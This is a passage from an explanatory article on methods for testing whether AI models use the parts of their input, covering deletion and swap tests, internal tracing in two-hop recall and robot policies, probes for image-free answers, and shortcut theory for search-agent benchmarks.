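In a smaller experiment with 73 of the questions, the original versions had a necessity rate of 23.3%. Inventing the names and rewriting the evidence raised it to 57.9%, and adding both kinds of competing chain raised it to 91.3%. The first increase fits the explanation that models had been answering from memory, but the experiment changed the names and the evidence together, so it can't separate their effects.

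A high necessity rate also has to be accompanied by high accuracy. When a deletion leaves a gap in the correct chain, a complete competing chain can lead the model to a wrong answer, which raises the rate. With the full text, both chains are complete, so a model that chose between them at random would often be wrong. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate measures whether an answer survives a deletion and doesn't establish how the model used the evidence internally.

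They also wrote 216 questions about invented facts and scattered the evidence through long documents, with prompts of up to about 575,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Claude Opus 5 answered 82.6% correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5% and the weakest of the 16 models 26.1%. For the three models that the researchers audited by deletion, the necessity rate was at least 96.5%. The questions follow the style of an existing benchmark, LongBench v2, on which the same 16 models had all scored between 58.3% and 72.2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first on LongBench v2 but twelfth on the new questions. This doesn't prove that its earlier lead came from shortcuts, because the two sets of questions are alike only in style and may require different abilities.

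## Third test: change one part and see whether the answer changes

In a swap test, the tester changes one part of a question so that it has a different right answer, then checks whether the model gives that answer. Deleting a fact usually leaves the question without a right answer, so the tester can learn only whether the model still gives its old answer.

1. Choose a question that the model answers correctly. If it gets the original wrong, its answer to the altered version is hard to interpret.
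2. Change one part so that the correct answer changes, and keep everything else exactly as it was.
3. Check that the altered question is natural and has one right answer, preferably by giving it to someone who hasn't seen the original.
4. Ask the model the altered question and record which answer it gives, not only whether the answer is right.
5. Make another change of about the same size that should not affect the answer, and record how often the model's answer changes anyway.

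A swap test gives the model under study a complete question of a familiar kind, so the answers are evidence of how that model normally works. A partial-input test mainly measures which shortcuts the data allow.

The fourth step matters because wrong answers can have different causes.

| Answer after the change | Likely meaning | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| The new correct answer | The part affects the answer | The model reacts to a single keyword, or guessed |
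| The old answer | Other parts, or memory, determine the answer | The model didn't detect the change, or can't do the new task |
| Something else | The part has some effect, but not the right one | The input confused the model, or it fell back on a default answer |

The best-known early version of the method in language research is the contrast set, which Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts on ten datasets, often their creators, in effect wrote separating items by hand, editing test items in small ways that usually changed the right answer. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the original tests.

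### A purple banana

In September 2026 Xie and Alanwar published a swap test of six open vision-language models. They recoloured photographs of objects that have a usual colour, producing purple bananas and green stop signs. They marked the object with a box and asked either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?"

On clear images, the models gave the new colour 64% to 79% of the time, so they were mostly using the picture. Naming the object lowered the probability of the new colour by 4 to 9 percentage points, a statistically clear effect in five of the six models. For things with no usual colour, such as cars and umbrellas, naming the object either made no difference or raised the probability by up to 9 points. The drop therefore probably comes from what the models have learned about the usual colours of things like bananas and stop signs.

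This comparison measures only the effect of the word. A model asked about "the object" can still recognise a banana by its shape and lean towards yellow, so the full influence of prior knowledge may be larger. However, the wrong answers may not all have been "yellow". The models were choosing among eleven colour words, so a model could also have been wrong by calling a purple banana pink, which would not be a sign that it had fallen back on the banana's usual colour.

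Xie and Alanwar also faded the colour in the photographs in stages. On clear images, naming the object removed 6% to 12% of the probability of the new colour. By the fourth stage it removed 10% to 36%, and the effect grew in five of the six models. This is not necessarily a fault, because when a photograph is almost grey, the usual colour of bananas is reasonable evidence about the colour of the one shown. Keeping the old answer is evidence of a shortcut only if the changed part is easy to see.

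Another of their experiments shows why it matters to check individual answers as well as averages. The models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line from an image and a sentence that gave a range. The image and the sentence sometimes indicated slightly different positions. On average, the answers often fell between the two, as if the models had combined them. But 39% to 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the sentence's range. Often, the models were copying the text in most trials and reading the image in the rest.

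### A voice that contradicts the words

The words and the voice in speech can conflict, as when someone says "I'm delighted" in a furious voice. Xie and Alanwar cite results from VoxParadox, a test with questions about the voice in recordings whose words suggest a different answer. Twelve audio models scored between 6% and 31%, and they gave the answer suggested by the words 64% of the time.

The 64% figure is more informative than the scores, because a model that couldn't interpret voices might score just as badly by guessing. But matching the words doesn't show that a model recognised the tone and overrode it, because a model that can't recognise tone has only the words to go on.

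One way to separate these explanations is to use words that carry no emotion, as *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) does in one condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the emotion 41.7% of the time when it had both the recording and the transcript, while most of the other models scored below 30% from the recording alone. These models were evidently poor at recognising tone even when the words didn't contradict it.

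Gemini 2.5 Pro also often answered "neutral" when the voice was clearly emotional. It may have been following the neutral words, or "neutral" may be its default when it is unsure. This condition can't distinguish these explanations, because both lead to the same answer. A better item would have words that suggest anger and a voice that expresses joy, so that the words, the voice and the default each give a different answer. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) extends the test beyond emotion to the speaker's identity and sarcasm, with 3,594 conflicts in all.

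Deliberate contradictions are rarer in everyday speech than in these tests. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) looked for mismatches between words and voice in three existing collections of speech. GPT-audio made more errors where the two differed more, but the association was modest (odds ratios of 1.15 to 1.25). When the transcript was misleading, adding the audio corrected the answer for almost a quarter of the mismatched utterances in MELD, a collection of group conversations, but for only about 3% in eNTERFACE. How much a model appears to use the voice therefore depends heavily on the recordings.

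### New instructions in familiar scenes

Several groups have built swap tests from LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark on which many policies succeed more than 90% of the time. They often combine the swaps with changes that should make no difference to the task. Continuing to do the original task is a failure after a swap but a success after an irrelevant change.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change, including new camera angles, different lighting and reworded instructions. Rewording lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. A policy that ignored its instructions would lose nothing from rewording, so a relatively small drop does not by itself show robust language understanding.

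The researchers therefore changed the task itself, for instance by replacing "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene that contained both. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too broad. Rewording the instructions cut OpenVLA's success from 76.5% to 26.8%, so the instructions did affect that policy. The replacement test also used scenes whose layout already identified the task. In LIBERO's Goal suite, where the layout doesn't identify the task, policies follow swapped instructions almost every time.

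A high score on reworded instructions is still ambiguous for newer policies. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy that succeeded on 91.2% of these trials, more than any policy it was compared with. The policy may understand the new wording well or may ignore the instruction, and only swapping in a different instruction can show which.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varies the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings, and requires every altered task to make sense and be physically possible. For policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original benchmark, success rates fell to as low as 0.0% when objects moved or the task changed. Moving an object is a swap test of the scene, because the instruction stays the same but the correct movement changes. On the Goal suite with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 38%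 of the time, while OpenVLA and π0, an earlier policy from the same company as π0.5, never succeeded.

When the researchers gave the robot the instruction "fdsgfdsgsd", it still picked up the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket. When they removed the salad dressing but kept the original instruction, the robot reached for the place where the dressing usually stood. These results show that the policy repeats a familiar movement, but they don't come from swap tests. Neither situation has a right action, so the results can't show whether the policy would have followed a different instruction that it could carry out.

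The usual LIBERO-PRO average also mixes the two kinds of change. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes a protocol that runs 200 trials for each of four changes (appearance, position, wording and task) and averages the four scores. A policy that always replayed one memorised movement could succeed in every trial with a new appearance or wording and fail every trial with a new position or task. Its average would be 50%, so papers need to report the four scores separately.

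In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) record which task the robot completes. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks that are possible in familiar LIBERO scenes but that the policies had rarely or never practised there. The table gives averages over the benchmark's four suites. The last column is a minimum because a robot could conceivably complete both tasks in one trial.

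| Policy | Completes the new task | Completes the old task | Completes neither, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | 21.0% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 45.4% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% | 25.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT almost always either did the old task or failed. π0's gripper, by contrast, touched the object named in the new instruction in 28.8% of trials, three times as often as π0 completed the new task. The instruction had therefore probably affected where the arm went in many of π0's failures.

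Fang and colleagues then removed the object the robots had practised with but kept the new instruction. In the suite where they tried this, average success rose from 20% to 40%. The practised object had evidently been attracting the robots, although a less cluttered scene may also have made the new task easier. The remaining failures could mean that the robots ignored the instruction or had never learned the movement it required.

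The same paper also reports results for the first test in this series, removing a part. On LIBERO's Spatial suite with no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 83.2% of the time, π0.5 68.2% and π0 28.0%. On the new tasks in those scenes, they touched the named object in 6.8%, 39.3% and 70.9% of trials, respectively. The better a policy did without an instruction, the less often it followed a new one. With only three policies this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the removal test, which takes less work, can help identify which policies most need a swap test.

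A robot policy may use some parts of an instruction and ignore others. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) changed the parts separately, using a simulator to confirm that the robot could grasp each object and reach each destination. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the 59 new ones. It succeeded in 29.3% of trials when the instruction named a different object, but failed all 260 trials in which the instruction named a different destination.

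Hou and Zhao conclude that such policies largely ignore language, a claim that can be checked with their own benchmark. A policy that ignored the instruction would behave the same way on all *k* tasks in a scene. If it can complete only one task per trial, its success rates on those tasks can add up to at most 100%, an average of 1/*k*. If it succeeded on 93.8% of trials with the original task, its success rates on all the new tasks in that scene could total only about 6%. π0.5 averaged 21.4% per new task, so the instruction must have affected its behaviour in at least some scenes.

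### Judges that ignore the criterion

Developers often use one model to judge the answers of another. Some judges compare two answers, while a reward model scores each answer to guide training. A judge's question has several parts: the prompt, the answers and often a criterion, such as whether an answer discourages unethical behaviour. A judge that ignores the criterion can still be right when the answers it generally prefers are also the ones that best meet the criterion.

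*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 3,725 comparisons of text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, each with a written criterion for choosing between the options. The researchers discarded 23% of the draft items because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because annotators disagreed about the verdict. They asked each model for its preference without the criterion, then supplied the criterion and asked again. With the criterion, accuracy was lower on items where the model's original preference differed from the correct verdict than on items where it matched, by 26.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

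A judge that ignored the criterion would get every item in the first group right and every item in the second wrong. Both judges were far from that, so the criterion clearly influenced them. The drop in accuracy from the first group to the second may exaggerate the effect of their preferences, because the first group contains all the items a judge gets right without the criterion, and those are probably easier.

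A proper swap would hold both answers fixed and replace the criterion with one that favours the other answer. Jin and colleagues' data may already allow this, because each pair of generated images has 7.6 criteria on average. A tester could look for pairs where two criteria lead to opposite verdicts and count how often a judge gets both right.

The test can also change the prompt and keep the response the same. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) concludes that reward models score a solution more on its internal consistency than on whether it fits the question. *Poolwise* (2026) tests for fit by scoring the same response under its own prompt and under prompts for three related tasks. For two of the reward models, DPA and Skywork-Llama-8B, the original prompt gave the highest score 94% to 97% of the time, which appears to be strong evidence that they check the response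 against the prompt.

A control weakens that evidence. When a fixed reply replaced the response, the original prompt still scored highest 43% of the time for DPA and 47% for Skywork-Llama-8B, compared with 25% by chance. Something about the original prompts raised the score regardless of the response. Five other reward models stayed at chance in this control, so their preference for the original prompt can't have come from the prompt alone.

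These results don't necessarily contradict the conclusion about consistency. A reward model might easily detect that a response is about the wrong task but not that a well-argued solution is for a slightly different problem.

### Edits that mislead

An edit can introduce a new shortcut. If every altered photograph has blurred edges around the object, a model could use the blur as a sign that the usual answer is wrong. Xie and Alanwar guarded against this by recolouring about a fifth of the objects that have a usual colour in that same colour, so that edited objects were not always oddly coloured. For yes-or-no questions, half of the edits should change the answer from "yes" to "no" and half from "no" to "yes". Otherwise a model that always says "no" will appear to follow the change.

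Changing one part can also make an item unnatural, in which case the original answer may still be sensible. For example, a listener who hears cheerful words in a flat synthetic voice may reasonably suspect a fault in the recording. Testing people on the same items helps identify these cases. If they also give the original answer, the item is probably unclear, and a model's failure on it isn't good evidence of a shortcut.

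An answer can also change because the edit is strange. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models with edits that should not affect their output. Adding a meaningless web link to the prompt significantly lowered 13 of 26 models' confidence in the better answer to chat questions. If the same edit had also changed the prompt's meaning, a tester might have attributed the drop to the new meaning.

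Even an ordinary change of wording can affect a score for the wrong reason. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave a reward model identical responses under prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. Responses scored higher under the "white" version of a prompt than under the "black" version, by 0.331 if they were originally written for the "white" version and by 0.153 if they were written for the "black" one. The prompt affected the scores, but mostly for reasons unrelated to how well the response answered it.

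The fifth step of the procedure measures how often the answer changes when it shouldn't, as Luo and colleagues did with their control pairs. The best evidence that a model uses a part is how much more often its answer changes when it should.

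## Fourth test: trace which parts the model uses internally

A swap test needs a part the tester can edit. When a model answers a two-hop question from memory, the facts it has to connect are stored in its weights, where they are hard to change. The tester can ask about a different starting point, but that makes a new question, which may have its own shortcut. A model that worked out the bridge entity and a model that skipped it give the same right answer. To tell them apart, the tester can choose questions that are unlikely to have a shortcut, or look at what happens inside the model.

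### How memory ties a question to its answer

The question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" has the bridge entity 1984 and the answer "the United States". A language model can answer it correctly without recalling 1984. Johansson is American, so the model learns to associate her with the United States from training text that mentions them together. It also learns to associate the Summer Olympics with the United States, which has hosted them more often than any other country. Neither association leads to the right answer when the question is about Ryan Gosling, a Canadian born in 1980, because the host that year was the Soviet Union.

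SOCRATES, a set of two-hop questions from 2024, leaves out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text, and questions that a model could guess from some of the words. This filtering is approximate because developers rarely publish their training text. On the remaining questions, when the best models knew both facts, they connected them about 80% of the time if the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that removing direct shortcuts cut models' performance by nearly a factor of three.

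### Two-hop recall in newer models

Newer models are better than older ones at answering multi-step questions without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a LessWrong post, tests models with questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death?" (Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.) Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.

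Detkov, Karish and colleagues published *ImplicitHop*, a larger comparison of open models with written reasoning switched off, in October 2026. They built chains of facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and tested a model on a chain only if the model could answer every step as a separate question. They dropped any chain in which two non-neighbouring entities had a direct link in Wikidata, or in which an entity's name appeared in the name of an earlier one.

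The table gives the range for the models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. When the facts were in the prompt, the researchers gave every entity an invented name and added 16 decoy chains with the same relations.

| Length of chain | Facts in the prompt, invented names | Facts in memory only |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 100% | 37–64% |
| Six hops | 4–29% | 2–6% |

These models can clearly connect two facts without writing anything down, so a general inability to take two steps doesn't explain their failures from memory. The 37–64% may still include some shortcuts, because two entities can often appear together in text without being linked in Wikidata. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, accuracy at six hops rose to 36–71%. Detkov and colleagues suggest that the models were combining the prompt with memory. Real names also restore any associations between the subject and the answer,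 so better chaining may not account for the whole gain.

Invented facts give the cleanest evidence because no training text can link an invented subject to the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on such facts. The models failed to connect two invented facts but could sometimes connect an invented fact to a real one. That success is hard to explain as a shortcut, so at least some two-hop recall is genuine.

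The ability seems to develop late. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models trained from scratch were given seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about a birth year. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, no model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The largest Transformers (the standard design for language models) reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

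### Looking for the bridge entity

If a model takes both hops, the bridge entity should appear somewhere in its internal activity. For the question of which country the director of *Persona* came from, that entity is Ingmar Bergman. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) looked for the bridge entity in four fairly small models. At each layer, a model represents every token of the question as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers took hidden states from the last token of the subject's name at a range of fairly early layers. They inserted each one into a separate prompt that asked the model to identify it, then checked whether the reply named the bridge entity.

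They did this for 1,500 right answers and 1,500 wrong ones from each model.

| Model | Bridge entity found when the answer was right | Bridge entity found when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 48.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 58.5% | 44.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 64.9% | 46.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 52.9% | 29.6% |

So the method didn't detect the correct bridge entity for a third to a half of the right answers. On SOCRATES, the largest Gemma model answered only 3.4% of questions correctly, and the method detected the bridge entity for 36.4% of those answers. That detection rate is surprisingly low for a dataset designed to exclude shortcuts, which suggests that the method misses some bridge entities.

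Bhan and colleagues also asked each model to explain its answer afterwards, and compared the bridge entity in the explanation with the ones they had found inside the model. Three combinations are especially relevant to shortcuts.

- In 12.8% to 27.8% of right answers, the explanation named a wrong bridge entity, and neither that entity nor the correct one turned up inside. The researchers call this shortcut learning, because the model may have gone directly from the subject to the answer.
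- In 15.3% to 20.0%, the explanation named the correct bridge entity, but the search didn't find it. The model may have worked it out only when asked to explain.
- In 5.2% to 8.1%, the explanation named a wrong bridge entity that did turn up inside. A model that took the director of *Persona* to be some other Swede would still answer "Sweden".

In the last case, the model may well have taken both hops but got a fact wrong, so it hasn't necessarily ignored any part of the question.

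The label "shortcut learning" is too confident, because failing to find a bridge entity doesn't prove that it is absent. The search covered one token and, in the Gemma models, seven layers. It relied on earlier evidence that models work out the bridge entity there, but *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether hops follow the order of the layers. A bridge entity could also be present in a form that the separate prompt doesn't turn into words.

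### Present but unused

Finding the bridge entity doesn't prove that the model used it either. In the smallest Gemma model, it turned up almost as often for wrong answers as for right ones. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that higher layers often fail to use a bridge entity that the model has correctly retrieved.

Researchers call information decodable if it can be read from a model's internal activity. They often test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as an object's shape, from the model's hidden states. In the red-and-round example, a probe might identify the shape perfectly even if the network's answers depend only on colour. The network receives the whole image, so its hidden states can contain traces of the shape that have no effect on the output. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that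 the network uses shape to answer.

To show that a model uses the information, a tester has to change or block it inside the model, leave the input as it was, and see whether the answer changes. Pan and colleagues describe one such intervention, back-patching, which takes a hidden state from a later layer and inserts it at an earlier one, so that the layers in between process it a second time. This corrected some failed two-hop answers, which suggests that those models had found the bridge entity too late for the remaining layers to use it. A tester could not have learned this from either the wrong answer or the presence of the bridge entity alone.

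### A robot that finds the object but reaches elsewhere

Robots are an especially clear case because the arm's direction shows which information controls it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested six policies on five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite, using scenes from LIBERO-PRO. It recorded where the gripper first closed, which is more informative than whether the task succeeded.

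They first swapped the requested object with another one and left the instruction unchanged. Five of the policies closed the gripper at the object's old location in 796 of 800 trials and never on the object. The sixth, π0.5, closed it on the object in 42 of 200 trials.

This can't show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm to the old place, because both were associated with that place in training. The researchers therefore kept each scene the same but requested a different object, one that wasn't where it had been in training. The arm could now go to three different places: the scene's usual target, the requested object's position in training, or its actual position.

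| Policy | Trials | Scene's usual target | Requested object's place in training | Requested object itself | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues call the behaviour of OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA a scene shortcut, because the arm does the scene's usual task whatever the instruction. They call the behaviour of the three π policies an instruction shortcut, because the arm goes to a memorized location for the named object and the object's position in the image has little effect. The π policies would all have passed a swap test that recorded only whether a new instruction changed the movement. The instruction shortcut may also explain why π0.5 so often completed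 neither task in Xie and Alanwar's swaps on the same suite, if the arm was going to where the named objects used to be.

The researchers then examined attention, which lets each token in these models draw information from others. They measured how strongly the tokens for an object's name drew on each patch of the camera image. In π0.5, attention to a moved object was on average 6.4 times the image average when the instruction named that object, and 1.3 times when it named something else. The policy had apparently located the object by name, although the arm usually went elsewhere. In the four other policies measured, attention to the named object was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the image average.

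The difference arose before any training on LIBERO. All three π policies were built on the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, whose attention follows a moved object. The general robot training that produced π0 and π0-FAST had already removed this pattern, while π0.5 kept it.

### Cutting two routes through the model

Attention that follows the object could mean either that π0.5 has the object's location but doesn't use it, or that the location does affect the arm but something else outweighs it. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement in π0.5. On the image route, the image tokens draw on the instruction, and the tokens that produce the movement then draw on the image. On the direct route, the movement tokens draw on the instruction directly. Blocking either route leaves the camera images, the instruction and the other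 route intact.

If the policy ignored the object's location, cutting the image route should not change how often it reached the object. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where a different task's object usually stands, so the arm might have gone there by repeating its usual movement for that other task. The researchers excluded those reaches from the main count, which lowers the figure for the unaltered policy to 29.

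| π0.5, 200 trials each | Reached the moved object | Went to the object's old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route cut | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route cut | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both routes cut | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The success count includes the two excluded tasks but the reach count does not, so there were more successes than reaches when the direct route was cut. With those tasks included, cutting the direct route raised reaches from 43 to 104. A repeat with 250 trials per condition gave the same pattern.

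All 29 reaches disappeared without the image route, so the location had been affecting the arm all along, and the direct route had been counteracting its effect. To see what the direct route carries, the researchers fed it the instruction for a second object while the image tokens still received the original request for orange juice. In 16 of 50 trials, the arm went to where the second object had stood in training. It never went there when the direct route carried the original instruction or nothing.

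In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route cut. The object's name and its position in the image had always led to the same place in training, so the effect of the direct route became visible only when the object moved. Someone who tested only the original scenes might reasonably have concluded that the direct route hardly mattered. An intervention therefore needs separating items for the same reason that an accuracy test does.

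Neither route is simply good or bad. With both cut, the instruction could not affect the movement, but the arm still went to the old place in 86 trials, so the scene must have been enough to send it there. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the instruction tokens already contain information from the image, so the direct route isn't purely verbal. In π0, neither cut produced any reaches to the moved object by the stricter count, which fits the lack of any sign that the model had located the object.

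### Correcting the movement as it is produced

Cutting the direct route still left most trials without a counted reach, so Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the image route. Their method, Pathway-Separated Guidance, changes how π0.5 produces a movement without any further training. The policy starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement over several steps. At each step it predicts a velocity, *v*, which determines how the numbers change. The method calculates this prediction three times:

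1. with both routes open, giving *v*;
2. with the main camera's image tokens unable to draw on the object names, giving *v*₁;
3. with the direct route cut, giving *v*₂.

The difference *v* − *v*₁ is the contribution of the image route. The policy then uses

*v*₂ + 5(*v* − *v*₁)

instead of *v*. This removes the direct route's contribution and adds five times the image route's. The opening and closing of the gripper stay as they were.

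On the Object suite with moved objects, the arm reached the object in 52.6% of trials with the correction, compared with 22.0% without it. The policy completed the task in 40.8% of trials, compared with 16.6% before. On the original LIBERO tasks, success fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The correction also increased the time for each prediction from about 0.16 seconds to about 0.25. The researchers chose the strength of the correction partly using trials that they later counted in these results. On trials that shared neither a task nor a starting position with the ones used for that choice, the gain was smaller, with success rising from 13.9% to 28.2%.

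Strengthening the effect of the whole instruction, as an earlier method does, was much less useful. It left success on the moved objects almost unchanged, at 16.4%, and cut success on the original tasks to 87.7%. When asked for the alphabet soup, the robot reached for it 5 times out of 50, down from 21, and most of the misses went to the butter, which was now in the soup's old place. A developer who diagnosed the problem as "the robot ignores language" would probably have chosen this method, which would have strengthened the instruction shortcut.

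The correction depends on the policy having already located the object. It added no reaches for the BBQ sauce in this test, and the name "BBQ sauce" didn't draw more attention to the sauce than other objects' names did. On π0, it raised reaches only from 0 to 6 of 500, with no successes. Distance also limits it. In a separate set of scenes, the corrected π0.5 reached only 17 of 246 objects that had moved more than 30 cm. All the trials were simulated with one robot arm, so the size of the gain on a real robot is unknown. Retraining can do better on moved objects. One retrained policy reached them in 78.8% of trials on the Object suite.

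### Probes for answers that don't come from the image

Similarly, a vision-language model that answers correctly when given an image may have used the image, or it may have given the same answer it would have given without it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the model's hidden states to distinguish these two cases.

To get examples of each kind, they labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model without the image said it couldn't answer. To stop a probe from just learning which topics go with which label, they rephrased every question four times and looked for pairs about the same image that received different labels. They also trained a classifier on the text of the responses alone to measure how well the wording predicted the label, where guessing would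 score 50%.

| Model | Benchmark | Probe on hidden states | Text classifier | Probe on the change when the image is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
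| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% |

The probes on hidden states beat the text classifier in all six rows, but by three points or less in two of them. Only the radiology questions of VQA-RAD show a clear advantage for the probes in both models.

The probe behind the much stronger results in the last column may mostly detect whether the model's two responses were alike. It received the difference between the hidden states with and without the image, and its labels also came from comparing the responses in those two conditions. If the model answers with the image and declines without it, the hidden states will differ for that reason alone.

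Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirage answers have two sources. The model may answer from the wording of the question, or it may form an internal representation of an image it was never given and answer from that. They base this partly on how much a question's wording raises the probability of the right answer, compared with a prompt that asks only "What is the answer?" For Ovis2.5-2B, the wording raised that probability on average in MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA but not in VQA-RAD, where the probes worked best. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. If they are right, rewriting questions to remove giveaways would address only one source.

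The labels are a more basic problem, because they can count an answer as a mirage even if the model used the image when it had one. A swap test would give better labels. To find out whether the pattern detected by a probe affects the answer, researchers could remove that pattern from the hidden states and test whether the model becomes more likely to change its answer when the image changes.

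## Search agents with many clues: finding the shortest route to an answer

A search agent is a language model that can search the web and open pages. It leaves a log of everything it looked up, so a tester can often use the log, rather than the model's internal activity, to find out which parts of a question it worked on.

Test questions for these agents usually give many clues about one unnamed person, place or work. The agent searches and reads the results, repeating this until it answers. BrowseComp, a widely used benchmark of this kind, grades only the final answer, so an agent can get full credit after confirming a single clue.

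### The cheapest set of clues

*FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of what makes a search question hard and a method, FORT, for writing questions that resist shortcuts. The theory treats each clue as a condition that a candidate either meets or doesn't. Only the answer meets all of them. An identifying subset is any set of the clues that rules out every other candidate.

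The theory then imagines an ideal solver with three restrictions:

- It has no prior knowledge of the subject.
- It can search only for names and values that appear in the question or in earlier results.
- It answers only after its results have confirmed every clue in some identifying subset.

For an identifying subset *P*, let Q(*P*) be the smallest number of searches that can confirm all its clues. The solver must confirm an identifying subset before it stops, so every successful run takes at least as many searches as the smallest Q(*P*) among the question's subsets. The average number of searches over successful runs therefore has the same lower bound.

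Two other quantities put a floor under Q(*P*). M(*P*) is the number of searches needed to confirm the clues if the solver knew every useful search term in advance. D(*P*) is the length of the longest unavoidable chain in which each search needs something found by the one before. To look up the other students of someone's adviser, for instance, the solver must first find the adviser's name. Putting these together, with each minimum taken over all identifying subsets:

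searches needed ≥ min Q(*P*) ≥ min max(M(*P*), D(*P*)).

Adding a clue to a question that already has a single answer can never increase the minimum amount of searching needed to find that answer. Every set of clues that was enough to identify it before is still enough, and the new clue may create a set that requires less searching.

### Five clues and one search

Suppose a question asks which of 5,000 composers meets the five conditions below. The figures are invented.

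| Clue | Composers who fit it | Composers who fit the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Born in a port city | 900 | 1 |
| Studied law | 150 | 1 |
| Taught at a conservatory | 1,400 | 1 |
| Died in the 1920s | 400 | 1 |
| Wrote a concerto for tuba and glass harmonica | 1 | 3 |

Sixteen sets of these clues identify the composer, and all sixteen include the concerto. The set that takes the least searching is the concerto alone. If a search for the two instruments brings up a page that names the composer, one search is enough to answer the question, and the other four clues don't make it harder.

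If the last clue were instead "wrote a concerto for a brass instrument", which fits 250 composers, and any four of the clues left at least two candidates, only all five together would identify the answer. The minimum could still be just two searches, if a biography confirmed the first four clues and a list of works confirmed the fifth.

A real agent would probably need many more than two searches, because none of the clues leads straight to the right biography. A low minimum shows that a short route exists, but an agent may not find it. A high minimum is more informative because the ideal solver can't succeed with fewer searches, though a real agent still might by guessing or remembering. Nobody can calculate the exact minimum for the open web, because that would require knowing everyone who fits each clue.

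### Four ways to a cheap answer

Deng and colleagues identify four risks, and FORT has a control for each.

A search agent can answer a question with many clues by searching for only one of them. One question describes a year by four events, including a US television network's first regular colour broadcasts in the last week of June. An agent searched for that event alone, found 1951, and used the other clues only to check that answer. To prevent this, FORT uses a language model to choose facts that fit many candidates. For Marie Curie, it would choose "worked at a university in France" over "won Nobel Prizes in two different fields".

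**One page confirms several clues.** Another question describes a Pacific holding company through its origins in Samoa, its founder's career in hospitality and its purpose. A single search result named the company, Grey Investment Group, and supported several of these clues. To prevent this, FORT takes facts from different sources, such as Wikidata, Google Scholar and Google Maps. It also combines separate records to derive facts that probably appear on no page, such as that two artists performed at the same venue.

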